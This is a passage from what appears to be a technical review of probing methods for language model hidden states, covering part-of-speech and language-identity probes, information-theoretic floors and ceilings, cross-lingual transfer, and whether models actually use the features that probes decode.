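A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each hidden state from a few active latents out of a very large set. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* applied one with 131,072 latents to layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and trained probes on the result, using the English GUM treebank. It also compared several baselines:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
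|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 88 | 0.78 |
| Hidden state, layer 30 | 92 | 0.84 |
| SAE latents, layer 30 | 88 | 0.78 |
| SAE latents, random tag for each word | 54 | 0.42 |

In the last row, the probe does much worse on random tags than on real ones, and the study concludes from this that word identity plays only a minor role. The first row suggests a larger role, because a probe on the input embedding, which has no access to context, does exactly as well as the probe on the latents.

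The two results are compatible. Trained embeddings place nouns near other nouns, so a probe can learn the real tags of thousands of words from a few regularities, while it has to memorise random tags word by word. The control therefore shows that the probe isn't just memorising arbitrary pairs of words and tags, but not that the hidden state holds information about part of speech beyond the word itself. The four-point improvement from the input embedding to the full hidden state is better evidence on that question.

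Four points is less than the improvement in RoBERTa, where accuracy rose from 90.8% for the embedding to 97.6% at layer 4. Differences in the models and in how each word is represented may explain part of this gap. Llama-3-8B processes text from left to right, so it can't use the words that follow, while RoBERTa can use context on both sides. The study also represents each word by its first token, so when the tokenizer splits a word, the model hasn't reached the rest of it. Hewitt and colleagues averaged over all the pieces of a word.

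The study then selected the 498 latents that were most useful for at least one tag, and a probe on these alone was about 87% accurate. Replacing them all with randomly chosen latents reduced accuracy to 24%. Some of that drop is expected, because most latents are inactive on any given word and a random selection will often give the probe little information. The number of selected latents fell only slightly with depth, from 530 at layer 2 to 501 at layer 15 and 498 at layer 30.

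Many of the selected latents respond to a word's form as well as its grammatical role. Latents for verbs also tended to be active on nouns with the same spelling, as in "to drink" and "the drink". Prepositions and subordinating conjunctions shared latents, partly because English uses words such as "after" and "since" for both. In simple test sentences where the determiner was always "the", the latents for determiners did not vary, so they could have been tracking that one word. The study therefore treats the small number of latents for such closed classes mainly as a sign that these classes contain few distinct words, not as direct evidence of a more abstract grammatical category.

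## Can bits about language and bits about part of speech be compared?

Information about language and information about part of speech are both measured in bits, but the two labels have different entropies, so the maximum number of bits differs between them. Studies nonetheless often describe a layer as holding more grammar or meaning and less language identity. Riemenschneider and Frank, for example, write that language-specific information "diminishes in the middle layers". Such a claim may compare one label at two layers, which is fairly safe, or two labels at one layer, which is much harder to justify.

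### Each label has its own scale

Suppose a corpus contains equal amounts of text in four languages, so the language label has an entropy of 2 bits. Its part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.2 bits. At some layer, linear probes extract 1.9 bits about language and 2.4 bits about tags. The probes extract half a bit more about tags, but they recover 95% of the language entropy and only 75% of the tag entropy. Whether the layer has more information about part of speech than about language therefore depends on whether we compare bits or percentages.

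Both figures also depend on how the researcher draws up the labels. Here are some variations on the example, with the same model and the same kind of probe:

| Labels | Entropy (bits) | V-information (bits) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four languages | 2.0 | 1.9 | 95 |
| Four more languages, all easy to identify | 3.0 | 2.9 | 97 |
| Four more languages, each indistinguishable from one of the originals | 3.0 | 1.9 | 63 |
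| Full tag set | 3.2 | 2.4 | 75 |
| Tags merged where the probe confuses them | 2.6 | 2.3 | 88 |
| Tags merged where the probe never confuses them | 2.6 | 1.8 | 69 |

Adding four easy languages is enough to give the layer more bits about language than about tags. Merging tags removes 0.6 bits of entropy in both of the last two rows. The share rises if the probe often confuses the merged tags, such as nouns and proper nouns, because most of its loss disappears too, but falls if the probe never confused them, because the whole loss of 0.8 bits remains. The entropy of the language label also depends on the mix of text, and would be only 0.85 bits if 85% of the corpus were in one language and 5% in each of the others.

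Dividing by the entropy does provide a fixed zero, which accuracy lacks. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell, 2020) probed for grammatical attributes such as tense and case in 36 languages. On Latin, its probe averaged slightly over 65% accuracy, the same as always guessing the most common value, and the normalised mutual information was roughly zero. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) uses the same normalised score to average its results over many pairs of languages and attributes. Normalising gives every label the same endpoints, but as the table shows, 75% on one label still doesn't mean the same thing as 75% on another.

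Comparing layers avoids most of this. For one label, one corpus and one probe family, the entropy term cancels, so the gain in V-information from one layer to another equals the drop in probe loss. A researcher can therefore report that V-information about tags rose by 0.2 bits from one layer to the next while V-information about language fell by 0.1 bits. Deciding whether the gain outweighs the loss still requires a common scale. A difference for tags is also less reliable than an equal difference for language, because the tag probe has more weights to learn and so a larger estimation error.

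For language, the differences between layers may be tiny. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, accuracy was so high after layer 0 that the layers were hard to rank. Martins and Dunn suggest describing layers by how strongly they express language identity, which suits the evidence better than dividing them into those that contain it and those that don't.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

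Zero and the full entropy may also be the wrong endpoints. A probe can predict most tags from the word alone, and a sentence may not settle every tag. Garg replaces them with two reference points that depend on the data. Let $T$ be the quantity a probe predicts, $I$ everything the model receives, and $O$ some simpler part of that input. The best $R^2$ that any predictor could achieve from each is

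$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

The first value is the floor and the second is the ceiling. The gap between them is the headroom, and the score of a probe on the hidden state is the share of the headroom it recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

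A probe can score below the floor because hidden states may lose information. A score at or below the floor gives no evidence that the hidden state contains anything beyond $O$.

Garg's test with small transformers, mentioned earlier, illustrates the formula. The models receive the results of several simulated studies, each with its sampling variance, and estimate the underlying effect. The best weights for the studies depend on these variances and on how much the true effects differ, which the model has to infer. The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The floor uses the sampling variances alone, and the ceiling uses the reported effects as well. Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise dominated.

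| Data | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom | Probe $R^2$ | Share recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 78 |
| Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 82 |

The share of headroom recovered rose slightly while the raw score fell, but the rise is within the variation between training runs. Noisier results carry less information about how much the true effects differ, so the ceiling dropped and the probe's score dropped with it. The shift also raised the models' prediction error at least twelvefold, so a stable share doesn't mean a model performs as well as before.

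Headroom shrinks if the simple input already determines the target, which raises the floor, as in a language whose words rarely have more than one tag. It also shrinks if the full input doesn't reveal the answer, which lowers the ceiling. This happens when a left-to-right model processes an ambiguous word before the words that would disambiguate it.

### Reference points for the two labels

The same idea works in bits. If $L$ stands for log-loss, the share of headroom is

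$$\frac{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{state}}}{L_{\text{floor}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

and the label entropy cancels. If the probe on the hidden state also receives the floor's input, the numerator becomes conditional V-information.

For part of speech, a probe on the input embedding can again give the floor. The ceiling is how much information the model's input contains about the tag. Nobody knows this value, but a strong tagger can be used to estimate it. For a left-to-right model, the tagger should be given only the word and the text before it.

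The share of the headroom that a layer removes depends heavily on the ceiling. In the RoBERTa experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, the input embedding left a loss of 0.335 bits, and layer 8 reduced this by 0.227 bits. That is 68% of the headroom if sentences determine every tag, but 89% if even a perfect tagger would have a loss of 0.08 bits. When Garg reanalysed published probes on language models, most of the ceilings were unknown, so he set them to a perfect score. This can only make the share too low, whereas using a weak tagger's score as the ceiling would make it too high.

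For language identity, the ceiling is close to the full entropy, because a whole sentence nearly always identifies its language. The floor is harder to choose. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* lists script, tokenization and domain as properties that a method might measure instead of language. Suppose the four languages are English, French, Russian and Hindi. Script alone identifies Russian and Hindi but doesn't distinguish English from French, so the floor is 1.5 bits. The layer's 1.9 bits are then 80% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. If the token's spelling alone gives 1.8 bits, and we use that as the floor, the figure drops to 50%. Garg recommends reporting a series of floors, each using more of the input than the last, and choosing them before looking at the probe scores. Another possible baseline is a probe on a randomly re-initialised copy of the model, which Aduah and Meyer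 used for named entities.

If every language in the corpus has its own script, script alone identifies the language and leaves no headroom above it. When the headroom is small, the share is unstable. Garg reanalysed probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations scored 92% to 98%. One education probe scored 93% against a floor of 97%, giving a share of −117%. Language identity is just as easy to predict from a text's wording, so researchers should expect similarly unstable shares and report the raw losses beside them.

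### Tag frequencies differ between languages

A hidden state that contained only language identity would still help a probe predict part-of-speech tags. Suppose that a corpus is half French and half Finnish, and that 16% of the French tokens are determiners but only 2% of the Finnish ones, because French has articles and Finnish doesn't. The label "determiner or not" has an entropy of 0.44 bits in the whole corpus and 0.39 bits on average within a language. Knowing either the language or the label therefore gives 0.05 bits about the other.

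Adding the bits about language to the bits about tags can count this overlap twice. For mutual information, the correct sum is

$$I(\text{language}, \text{tag}; h) = I(\text{language}; h) + I(\text{tag}; h \mid \text{language})$$

where $h$ is the hidden state. The last term measures tags within each language. To estimate it with probes, a researcher can train a separate probe for each language, subtract its loss from that language's own tag entropy, and average the results. A hidden state that contained only language identity would then score zero. Measuring language identity among nouns alone, then among verbs, and so on removes the overlap from the other side.

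An alternative is to train one probe on all the languages, with the language label as an extra input. In a linear probe, the label can change only the constants, so the probe must use the same directions to identify nouns in French as in Finnish. Separate probes can use different directions for each language. If they have a clearly lower loss than the shared probe, and there is enough data for both, the model encodes tags partly in language-specific directions.

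### Testing a part-of-speech probe on another language

A stricter test of shared encoding is to train a part-of-speech probe on French and score it on Finnish without further training. Memorising French words helps little, except for names, numerals and punctuation that occur in both languages. In a similar case from Garg's reanalysis, a classifier trained on the wording of statements about which number is larger could tell true ones from false ones almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on statements about Spanish–English translations. Published probes on hidden states made the same transfer with 97% accuracy. Changing the dataset had reduced the wording baseline to chance, and the probes achieved nearly all of the possible improvement over it.

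A probe trained on French and applied to Finnish doesn't measure V-information about Finnish tags, because the definition uses the best probe for Finnish. It can do worse than the Finnish tag frequencies, which gives a negative number of bits. The cause may be only a constant offset between the two languages' hidden states. Suppose that on one coordinate French nouns are at +1 and other words at −1, while the Finnish values are all 3 higher. A French probe with its boundary at zero will label every Finnish word a noun. Subtracting each language's average hidden state can correct this, so transfer is worth reporting both with and without that step.

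The source probe also has to work in its own language. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes on XGLM-1.7B to tell correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in 17 languages, then tested each probe on the other 16. In four languages, the probe was at or below chance even on its own language. Across all 272 ordered pairs, transfer was worse between languages with more distant syntax (interval for the correlation −0.79 to −0.50). In a restricted analysis, the interval was −0.77 to +0.18, which includes zero. A good deal of the overall trend may therefore come from probes that failed in their own language.

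Good transfer may reflect shared vocabulary as well as shared grammar. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) studied part-of-speech taggers trained on one language and applied to another. Word overlap, family relationship and the ratio of distinct words to running words consistently mattered for choosing a source language. These were fully trained taggers, not probes, but a probe could benefit from shared words in the same way. Scoring the probe only on words that don't occur in the source language would reduce the problem.

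How well a probe transfers between languages can depend on which language it was trained on. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), probes trained to recognise grammatical English sentences worked to some extent in other languages, while probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

The best layer for transfer also varies. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) probed for problem difficulty and found that probes did best on the language they were trained on in deeper layers but transferred best from shallower ones. *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) probed for whether a question is within the model's knowledge and found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. These layer patterns differ, and neither label is grammatical, so the pattern for part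 of speech has to be measured with part-of-speech probes.

### Shared directions for grammar

The best-known evidence for shared part-of-speech directions comes from a single model, XLM-R. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) compared the directions in which the model's hidden states vary within each of 88 languages. After they subtracted each language's average, these directions were very similar in layers 6 to 11, where the typical difference was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

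They then used linear discriminant analysis to find axes that separate parts of speech, with 8,000 hidden states per tag drawn evenly from many languages. On axes chosen to separate nouns, verbs and adjectives, the states clustered by tag regardless of language. These axes remained similar from layer 1 to layer 10. Other axes separated the languages, roughly by family, and stayed stable through the middle layers. If both sets of axes persist in the same layers, a layer can encode part of speech without losing language identity.

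Chang and colleagues gave each token every tag it had anywhere in Universal Dependencies, so "walk" could count as both a noun and a verb in any sentence. Their axes may therefore reflect a word's usual tags more than its role in context. They judged the clusters from plots and reported no transfer accuracy. Shared axes also don't rule out additional, language-specific ones.

In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) averaged XLM-R's hidden states for each English part-of-speech tag, then subtracted that average from the hidden states of Italian words with the same tag. An Italian probe's accuracy on those words fell by about 70% on average, and the effect was smaller in Greek. Subtracting random vectors had little effect, but an English noun average contains whatever all hidden states have in common as well as what is specific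 to nouns. Subtracting the overall average first would have made a cleaner test.

More recent work studies larger models but uses different labels. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes for features such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. Using sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, they identified the 32 latents with the most influence on each probe. For the same grammatical feature, these sets overlapped by up to 50% between languages. Removing every latent shared by at least two languages reduced average probe performance in Llama-3-8B to 61%, and removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore depended mainly on a small group of highly multilingual latents.

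### Comparing form and meaning without a probe

de Seyssel, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminating Form and Meaning in Multilingual Models with Minimal-Pair ABX Tasks*, avoid training a classifier altogether. An ABX test takes three sentences and checks whether the vector for X is closer to A or to B. In their language test, X and A are French sentences with different meanings, say, and B is the Finnish translation of A. Since A and B mean the same thing, X should be closer to A only because of its language. In their meaning test, A is the Finnish translation of X, and B is another Finnish sentence. Both tests have a chance level of 0.5 and a maximum of 1.

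The experiment used about 100,000 triplets of each kind for each of 630 language pairs, with a retrained XLM-R and the average hidden state of each sentence. Language scores were highest in the lower layers, declined with depth and rose again at the last layer. Meaning scores started lower, rose quickly and stayed high until a slight drop at the end. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.66 across layers. This looks like good evidence, measured on matching scales, that meaning displaces language identity.

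But, like the similarity measures discussed earlier, an ABX score can change while a probe extracts just as much information. Suppose two coordinates encode content, a third is 1 for French and a fourth is 1 for Finnish. At an early layer, X is (1, 0, 1, 0) and A is (0, 1, 1, 0). B, the Finnish translation of A, has slightly different content and is (0.17, 1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of X is 0.5 with A and 0.08 with B, so the test correctly matches X with A. If the content coordinates triple at a later layer, the similarities become 0.10 and 0.15, and the test wrongly matches X with B even though the language coordinates haven't changed. This happens because ABX tests compare distances over all directions, while a probe can give no weight to directions that don't help it predict the language.

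The tests also concern meaning, not grammar. To relate them to part of speech, De Seyssel and colleagues regressed the accuracy of tag probes in 36 languages on the two ABX scores. Languages that were easier to tell apart from the others had lower tag accuracy, and the two scores together explained 37% of the variation in accuracy at the end of training. The language score also predicted worse transfer of taggers between languages, while the meaning score predicted neither accuracy nor transfer. The amount of training data doesn't seem to explain the pattern, but unusual grammar or a distinctive script might, since either could make a language both easy to recognise and hard to tag.

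### Reading an invented results table

The numbers in this table are invented. The corpus has equal amounts of four languages, and the tags have an entropy of 3.2 bits overall and 3.1 bits within a language. For language, the input embedding gives a floor of 1.5 bits, and the ceiling is 2 bits. For tags within a language, the floor is 2.6 bits and the ceiling is 3 bits.

| Measure (invented data) | Layer 2 | Layer 12 | Layer 22 |
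|---|---|---|---|
| Language (bits) | 1.95 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| Tags, all languages together (bits) | 2.80 | 2.97 | 2.90 |
| Tags within each language (bits) | 2.72 | 2.90 | 2.82 |
| Language, share of headroom (%) | 90 | 80 | 88 |
| Tags within each language, share of headroom (%) | 30 | 75 | 55 |
| Tags, probe trained on another language (bits) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Linear probes recover at least 95% of the entropy of language identity at every layer. They recover slightly less at layer 12, if the estimation error is well below 0.05 bits, but layer 12 is still not language-neutral.

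Part-of-speech tags are easiest to decode at layer 12 when all languages are taken together. That layer has 2.97 bits about tags and 1.90 bits about language identity, but we can't conclude that it holds more information about part of speech, because the maximum possible number of bits is different for each label.

When tags are measured within each language, the peak at layer 12 remains, so differences in tag frequency between languages don't explain it. Most of the 2.90 bits still come from the word itself, since the floor is 2.6 bits.

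**Shares of headroom.** Much of what context adds about tags becomes decodable between layers 2 and 12. At layer 12, the share of headroom is 80% for language and 75% for tags. This doesn't establish that language is more completely encoded there, because the shares depend on the choice of floor. With a floor of 1 bit, the language share would be 90%.

Testing a part-of-speech probe on a language it wasn't trained on suggests that the tested languages encode tags more similarly at layer 12 than at layer 2, though shared vocabulary might explain the difference. Probes still recover 1.90 bits about language identity at layer 12. By layer 22, the transferred probe has lost 0.7 bits about tags, while probes trained and tested on the same language have lost only 0.08. Either the tag directions have become more language-specific, or the languages' average hidden states have moved apart. Repeating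 the test after subtracting those averages would help show which.

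## Why can a probe find a feature that the model does not use?

A probe's score depends only on the hidden states and their labels, but whether the model uses a feature depends on what its later layers do with those states. A probe can therefore extract 1.90 of 2 possible bits about language identity from a layer, as in the invented table, even if nothing after that layer depends on the language.

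### A direction that later layers do not read

Imagine a model that reads French and Finnish text and only has to predict whether the next punctuation mark is a full stop or a comma. Its last hidden state has two coordinates. One, $e$, is 1 if the sentence is complete and −1 if it continues. The other, $l$, is 1 for French and −1 for Finnish. The output layer computes the full stop's score minus the comma's score as

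$$4e + 0 \cdot l$$

A linear probe that reads the language coordinate $l$ identifies the language every time, so with equal amounts of each language the V-information is the full 1 bit. After a complete French sentence, the hidden state is (1, 1) and the full stop has a probability of 98.2%. That probability stays the same if the language coordinate is deleted by setting it to zero or flipped to −1.

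Changing the zero weight to 0.5 makes the output depend on the language. The full stop's probability becomes 98.9% after a complete French sentence and 97.1% after a complete Finnish one. The hidden states stay the same, so every probe, whatever its family, gets the same score on both models and cannot distinguish them.

A weight of exactly zero is unlikely in a real language model. The output layer has a row of weights for each of tens of thousands of tokens and only a few thousand columns, so almost any change to the last hidden state will move some token's score. But the choice between two particular tokens depends only on the difference between their rows. For "are" and "is", the difference in scores is

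$$h \cdot (w_{\text{are}} - w_{\text{is}})$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and each $w$ is a row. A feature whose direction is at right angles to this difference has no effect on that choice, though it may matter a great deal for others. A claim that a model uses a feature should therefore name the outputs. A model that continues French text in French must use the language somewhere, but perhaps not when it chooses between a full stop and a comma.

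According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probing has shown that hidden states contain information beyond the model's next-token predictions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example from the last layer, where little except the output layer still processes the hidden state. It trained a linear probe only on trials where the model had answered wrongly. In one setting with about 50 candidates, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, even though the output layer had not given that answer the highest score.

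### Information carried along from the input

Transformer layers add to a token's vector, so whatever the input embedding contains tends to remain in later hidden states unless some layer cancels it. Even random layers pass on much of their input. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the easy feature was the value of one input, and a linear probe recovered it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

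*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model from a family with public checkpoints from throughout training. The prompts had the form "Which is greater, 64 or 84? Answer:", and a linear probe predicted whether the first or the second number was the right answer. The probe was already 86% accurate at step 0, when the model had random weights and couldn't have learned to compare numbers. No pair of numbers appeared in both the training and the test data, but individual numbers did, so the probe had probably learned a value for each number from its token and then made the comparison itself.

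After training, the probe was right every time, while the model scored the right number higher only 63% of the time. Without the result at step 0, this gap would suggest that the model computes the answer but doesn't use it.

Language identity is especially easy to carry along, because a token's spelling often reveals its language.

### Features that correlate with the one in use

Suppose a model uses a feature that agrees with the label "noun or not" for 95% of words. In German, this might be capitalisation, since German writers capitalise nouns. If the hidden states contain only this feature, a noun probe is right 95% of the time and, with balanced labels, extracts about 0.71 bits. The model does use the feature that the probe found, but that feature is only correlated with the noun label.

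On the remaining 5% of words, this probe is always wrong. A researcher who suspects a correlate can therefore collect words for which the correlate and the label disagree, and score the probe only on those. This doesn't help if nobody has thought of the correlate. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, suspect that probing can't determine which correlated property a hidden state encodes, or how many there are.

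The problem also occurs outside grammar. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites work by Sahoo and colleagues in which highly accurate probes exploited the format of the task.

### Training on tasks where the feature is useless

Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether a property has to be useful in training for a probe to find it later. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help the networks choose an answer. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

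For comparison, they trained the same networks on ordinary samples of equal size. They then froze all the networks and trained a probe, an MLP with 200 hidden units, to predict the property on other sentences, where the property did vary. The words that carried the property, such as the main verbs, differed between the probe's training and test sets, so the probe couldn't score well by memorising them.

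These are the probe accuracies for a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, property varied (%) | Pretrained word vectors, property constant (%) | Random word vectors, property varied (%) | Random word vectors, property constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
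| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, holding a property constant in training, so that it was useless for the task, lowered probe accuracy by an average of 0.8 points across four kinds of network and three properties, and never by more than 2.6 points. Much of the accuracy comes from the pretrained vectors, which already differ between "walks" and "walked". Training only on past-tense sentences does not push a network to erase that difference. When the vectors started out random, probe accuracy was much lower, but it was still above chance and about the same whether or not the property had varied in training.

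This doesn't show that the networks trained on ordinary pairs used tense; perhaps neither group did. A constant property is also a special case, because the network never has to handle irrelevant variation in it.

In a second experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, a network had to say whether two strings made of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings, so its presence gave no information about the answer. The network got every answer right, and a probe could still tell whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. In another version, every string that began with *a* contained a *c*, so the *c* gave partial information about the answer. The probe's accuracy was 91.1%, only slightly higher than when the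 *c* was inserted at random.

A recurrent network updates its state at every letter, so a *c* would be expected to leave a trace. Networks with fewer units kept less of this trace and did the task equally well, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason it remains. Training the network to hide the *c* from an adversarial classifier didn't remove the trace. At every strength of this training, a separate classifier could still detect the letter at least 94.5% of the time.

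### Decodable before the output depends on it

The networks in those experiments were small and are now dated, but *Learning to Read Out* shows a similar gap in transformers for grammatical number. One set of prompts has the form "The keys to the cabinet", after which "are" is correct and "is" is wrong. A linear probe on the last hidden state predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. The model's output counts as correct if the right verb scores higher than the wrong one, even if another token scores highest.

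The table gives accuracies in percent at several points in training, which lasts 143,000 steps. Step 512 is about 0.4% of the way through.

| Model and prompt | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Output, step 512 | Output, step 2,000 | Output, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 60 | 93 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-6.9B, "The judge by the street" | 43 | 95 | 49 | 90 | 97 |
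| Pythia-1B, "The keys to the cabinet" | 45 | 97 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Pythia-1B, "The judge by the street" | 53 | 98 | 48 | 93 | 97 |
| Pythia-1B, "The author that admires the senators" | 56 | 100 | 22 | 55 | 79 |

At step 512, the probes could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, but the models chose between the simple verb forms at chance. No subject noun appeared in both the training and test data, so the probes had to generalise to new nouns. For the simple prompts in Pythia-6.9B, probes given only the words of the prompt stayed near chance, as did probes given random numbers in place of hidden states. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored below 56%. Together with the low scores at step 0, these controls make it unlikely that the probes were getting number directly from the input.

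According to He and colleagues, the probe and the output layer use different directions. The probe learns its direction from the labels, while the output layer can use only the difference between its rows for the two verbs. Early in training, the hidden states separate singular from plural along a direction that this difference doesn't yet match.

They emphasise that the output layer is still learning at this stage. To test its role, they applied output layers from other checkpoints to the same hidden states. On ordinary text in nine languages, the step-1,000 output layer predicted the next token from the step-512 states 0.15 nats better than the step-512 output layer did. For verb agreement, though, the best of the other intermediate output layers was also at chance. So a slow output layer can't fully explain the agreement result, and the hidden states probably had to change as well.

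The gap was short for the simple prompts. By step 1,000, the next checkpoint in that part of the study, Pythia-1B gave the right verb the higher score in 80% of them. The gap did not appear for the choice between "herself" and "himself", where the probe and the output improved together.

A large gap remained at the end of training only in the last row of the table. But in "The author that admires the senators", the verb "admires" also agrees with the subject, so the probe could have recovered the subject's number from that verb. The gap would then be partly due to information carried along from the input.

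The experiment shows that at step 512 the models didn't yet use grammatical number to choose between these verb forms. Because it compares only two verbs, it can't rule out that number was already affecting other predictions.

### Predicting the hidden state from the feature

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the usual procedure. Their "encoding probe" is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a set of known features, such as the word, its part of speech and the speaker's identity. They measure the share of the hidden states' variance that the regression leaves unexplained (UV), then leave out one group of features and fit it again:

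$$\text{contribution of } f = \text{UV}(\text{all features except } f) - \text{UV}(\text{all features})$$

Unlike probe accuracy, the regression puts different features on one scale, so it shows which accounts for more of the hidden state. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. In the regression, however, sounds contributed more than speakers at every layer.

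The two methods disagreed most after fine-tuning. In a version of the model that Shen and colleagues trained to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify sounds from the top layers with moderate accuracy, but speaker identity explained nearly all of the variance in those layers and sounds explained almost none. In a version trained to transcribe speech, probes could identify speakers even though speaker identity explained very little of the variance.

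Shen and colleagues also applied the method to BERT, using one group of features for the word, represented by a fastText vector, and another for syntax. The word features contributed more, but the syntax features also made a separate contribution, so they conclude that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words explain.

That conclusion is probably right, given the results on conditional V-information, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The syntax group includes the word's position in the sentence, which BERT adds to every token's vector at the input. The fastText vectors also left out much about the words themselves. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them only 63% of the time, far below the usual accuracy of giving each English word its most frequent tag. Some of the contribution attributed to syntax may therefore come from the word's most frequent tag.

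The size of a feature group also affects its contribution. In wav2vec2, reducing the word vectors from 100 dimensions to 25 cut their contribution to 57% of its original value. It is therefore safer to compare the same feature across models than different features within one model.

An encoding probe still doesn't test whether the model uses a feature, and Shen and colleagues describe the method as observational. Suppose the language coordinate in the punctuation model is 10 for French and −10 for Finnish. That coordinate then accounts for 99% of the hidden state's variance, even though its output weight is still zero.

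The variance a feature explains can also understate how much the model uses it. In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the nonlinear feature had the same role in the output as the linear one but explained far less of the variance in the same kind of regression as an encoding probe. The linear feature's share of the variance kept growing long after the network had learned that feature, while it was learning the nonlinear one. They follow a stricter usage from neuroscience, in which activity represents something only if that thing can be reliably decoded from the activity and changing the activity changes behaviour in the expected way.

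### When the model uses a feature that the probe misses

Ravichander and colleagues write that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. A property that isn't in the hidden states can't affect anything computed from them. But a low score doesn't prove that the property is absent. In the XOR example, a linear probe misses a label that the model's next feedforward network could read. The architectural bottleneck principle is meant to prevent this kind of failure. Too little training data or a weight penalty can also make a probe miss a feature.

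A feature can also be spread over several tokens. Suppose two tokens each hold a random bit, and the model has to compute whether the bits differ. Neither hidden state alone carries any information about the answer, so even the strongest probe on a single token gets 0 bits. Attention can bring the two bits together in the next layer.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of error in one model, a 12-layer vision transformer that they fine-tuned to count the objects in simple images. The model divides each image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and computes its answer from one extra token that collects information from the rest. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the count from single tokens. They also copied a token's hidden state from one image into the model's processing of another and checked whether the answer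 changed.

| Token and layers | Count decodable by a linear probe? | Does copying the hidden state change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, early layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object, middle layers | Weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Answer token, middle layers | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Answer token, final layers | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

In the early layers, an object's token probably contains little more than the fact that there is an object in that place. That is not enough to predict the total, but adding one such token changes the total. In the middle layers, Huang and Chang took an object that was present in both a one-object and a two-object image, and copied its hidden state from the two-object image into the one-object image. The answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the image still had only one object.

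A probe would therefore have missed something that mattered in the middle layers, but it is less clear what, because copying a whole hidden state transfers everything in it, not only the count. With more objects, the answer moved towards the source image's count but often did not reach it, for example giving 2 when the source image had three objects, so the middle layers may hold only a rough version of the count. The probes also had only 750 training images for hidden states with 768 dimensions. That was enough for over 90% accuracy in the final layers, but a larger sample might have raised the scores in the middle layers.

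## How can one test whether the model uses the feature?

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature in the model's hidden states, running the rest of the model on the edited states and checking whether the output changes. They can delete the feature, give it another value or make it stronger, but it is hard to do this without changing anything else.

### Amnesic probing

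In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed deleting a feature and measuring how much worse the model becomes at its own task. They tested this on BERT, whose task is to predict a word for each position in a sentence.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden states.
2. Find the directions that the classifier reads and project them out of every hidden state. For a classifier with a single weight vector $w$, this replaces $h$ with $h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$, so the classifier now gives every token the same score.
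3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and project out its directions too. Repeat until accuracy is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited states and measure how often it still predicts the right word.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

Steps 1 to 3 are an existing method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Step 5 is necessary because removing enough directions from a model's hidden states may worsen its performance, whatever those directions encode.

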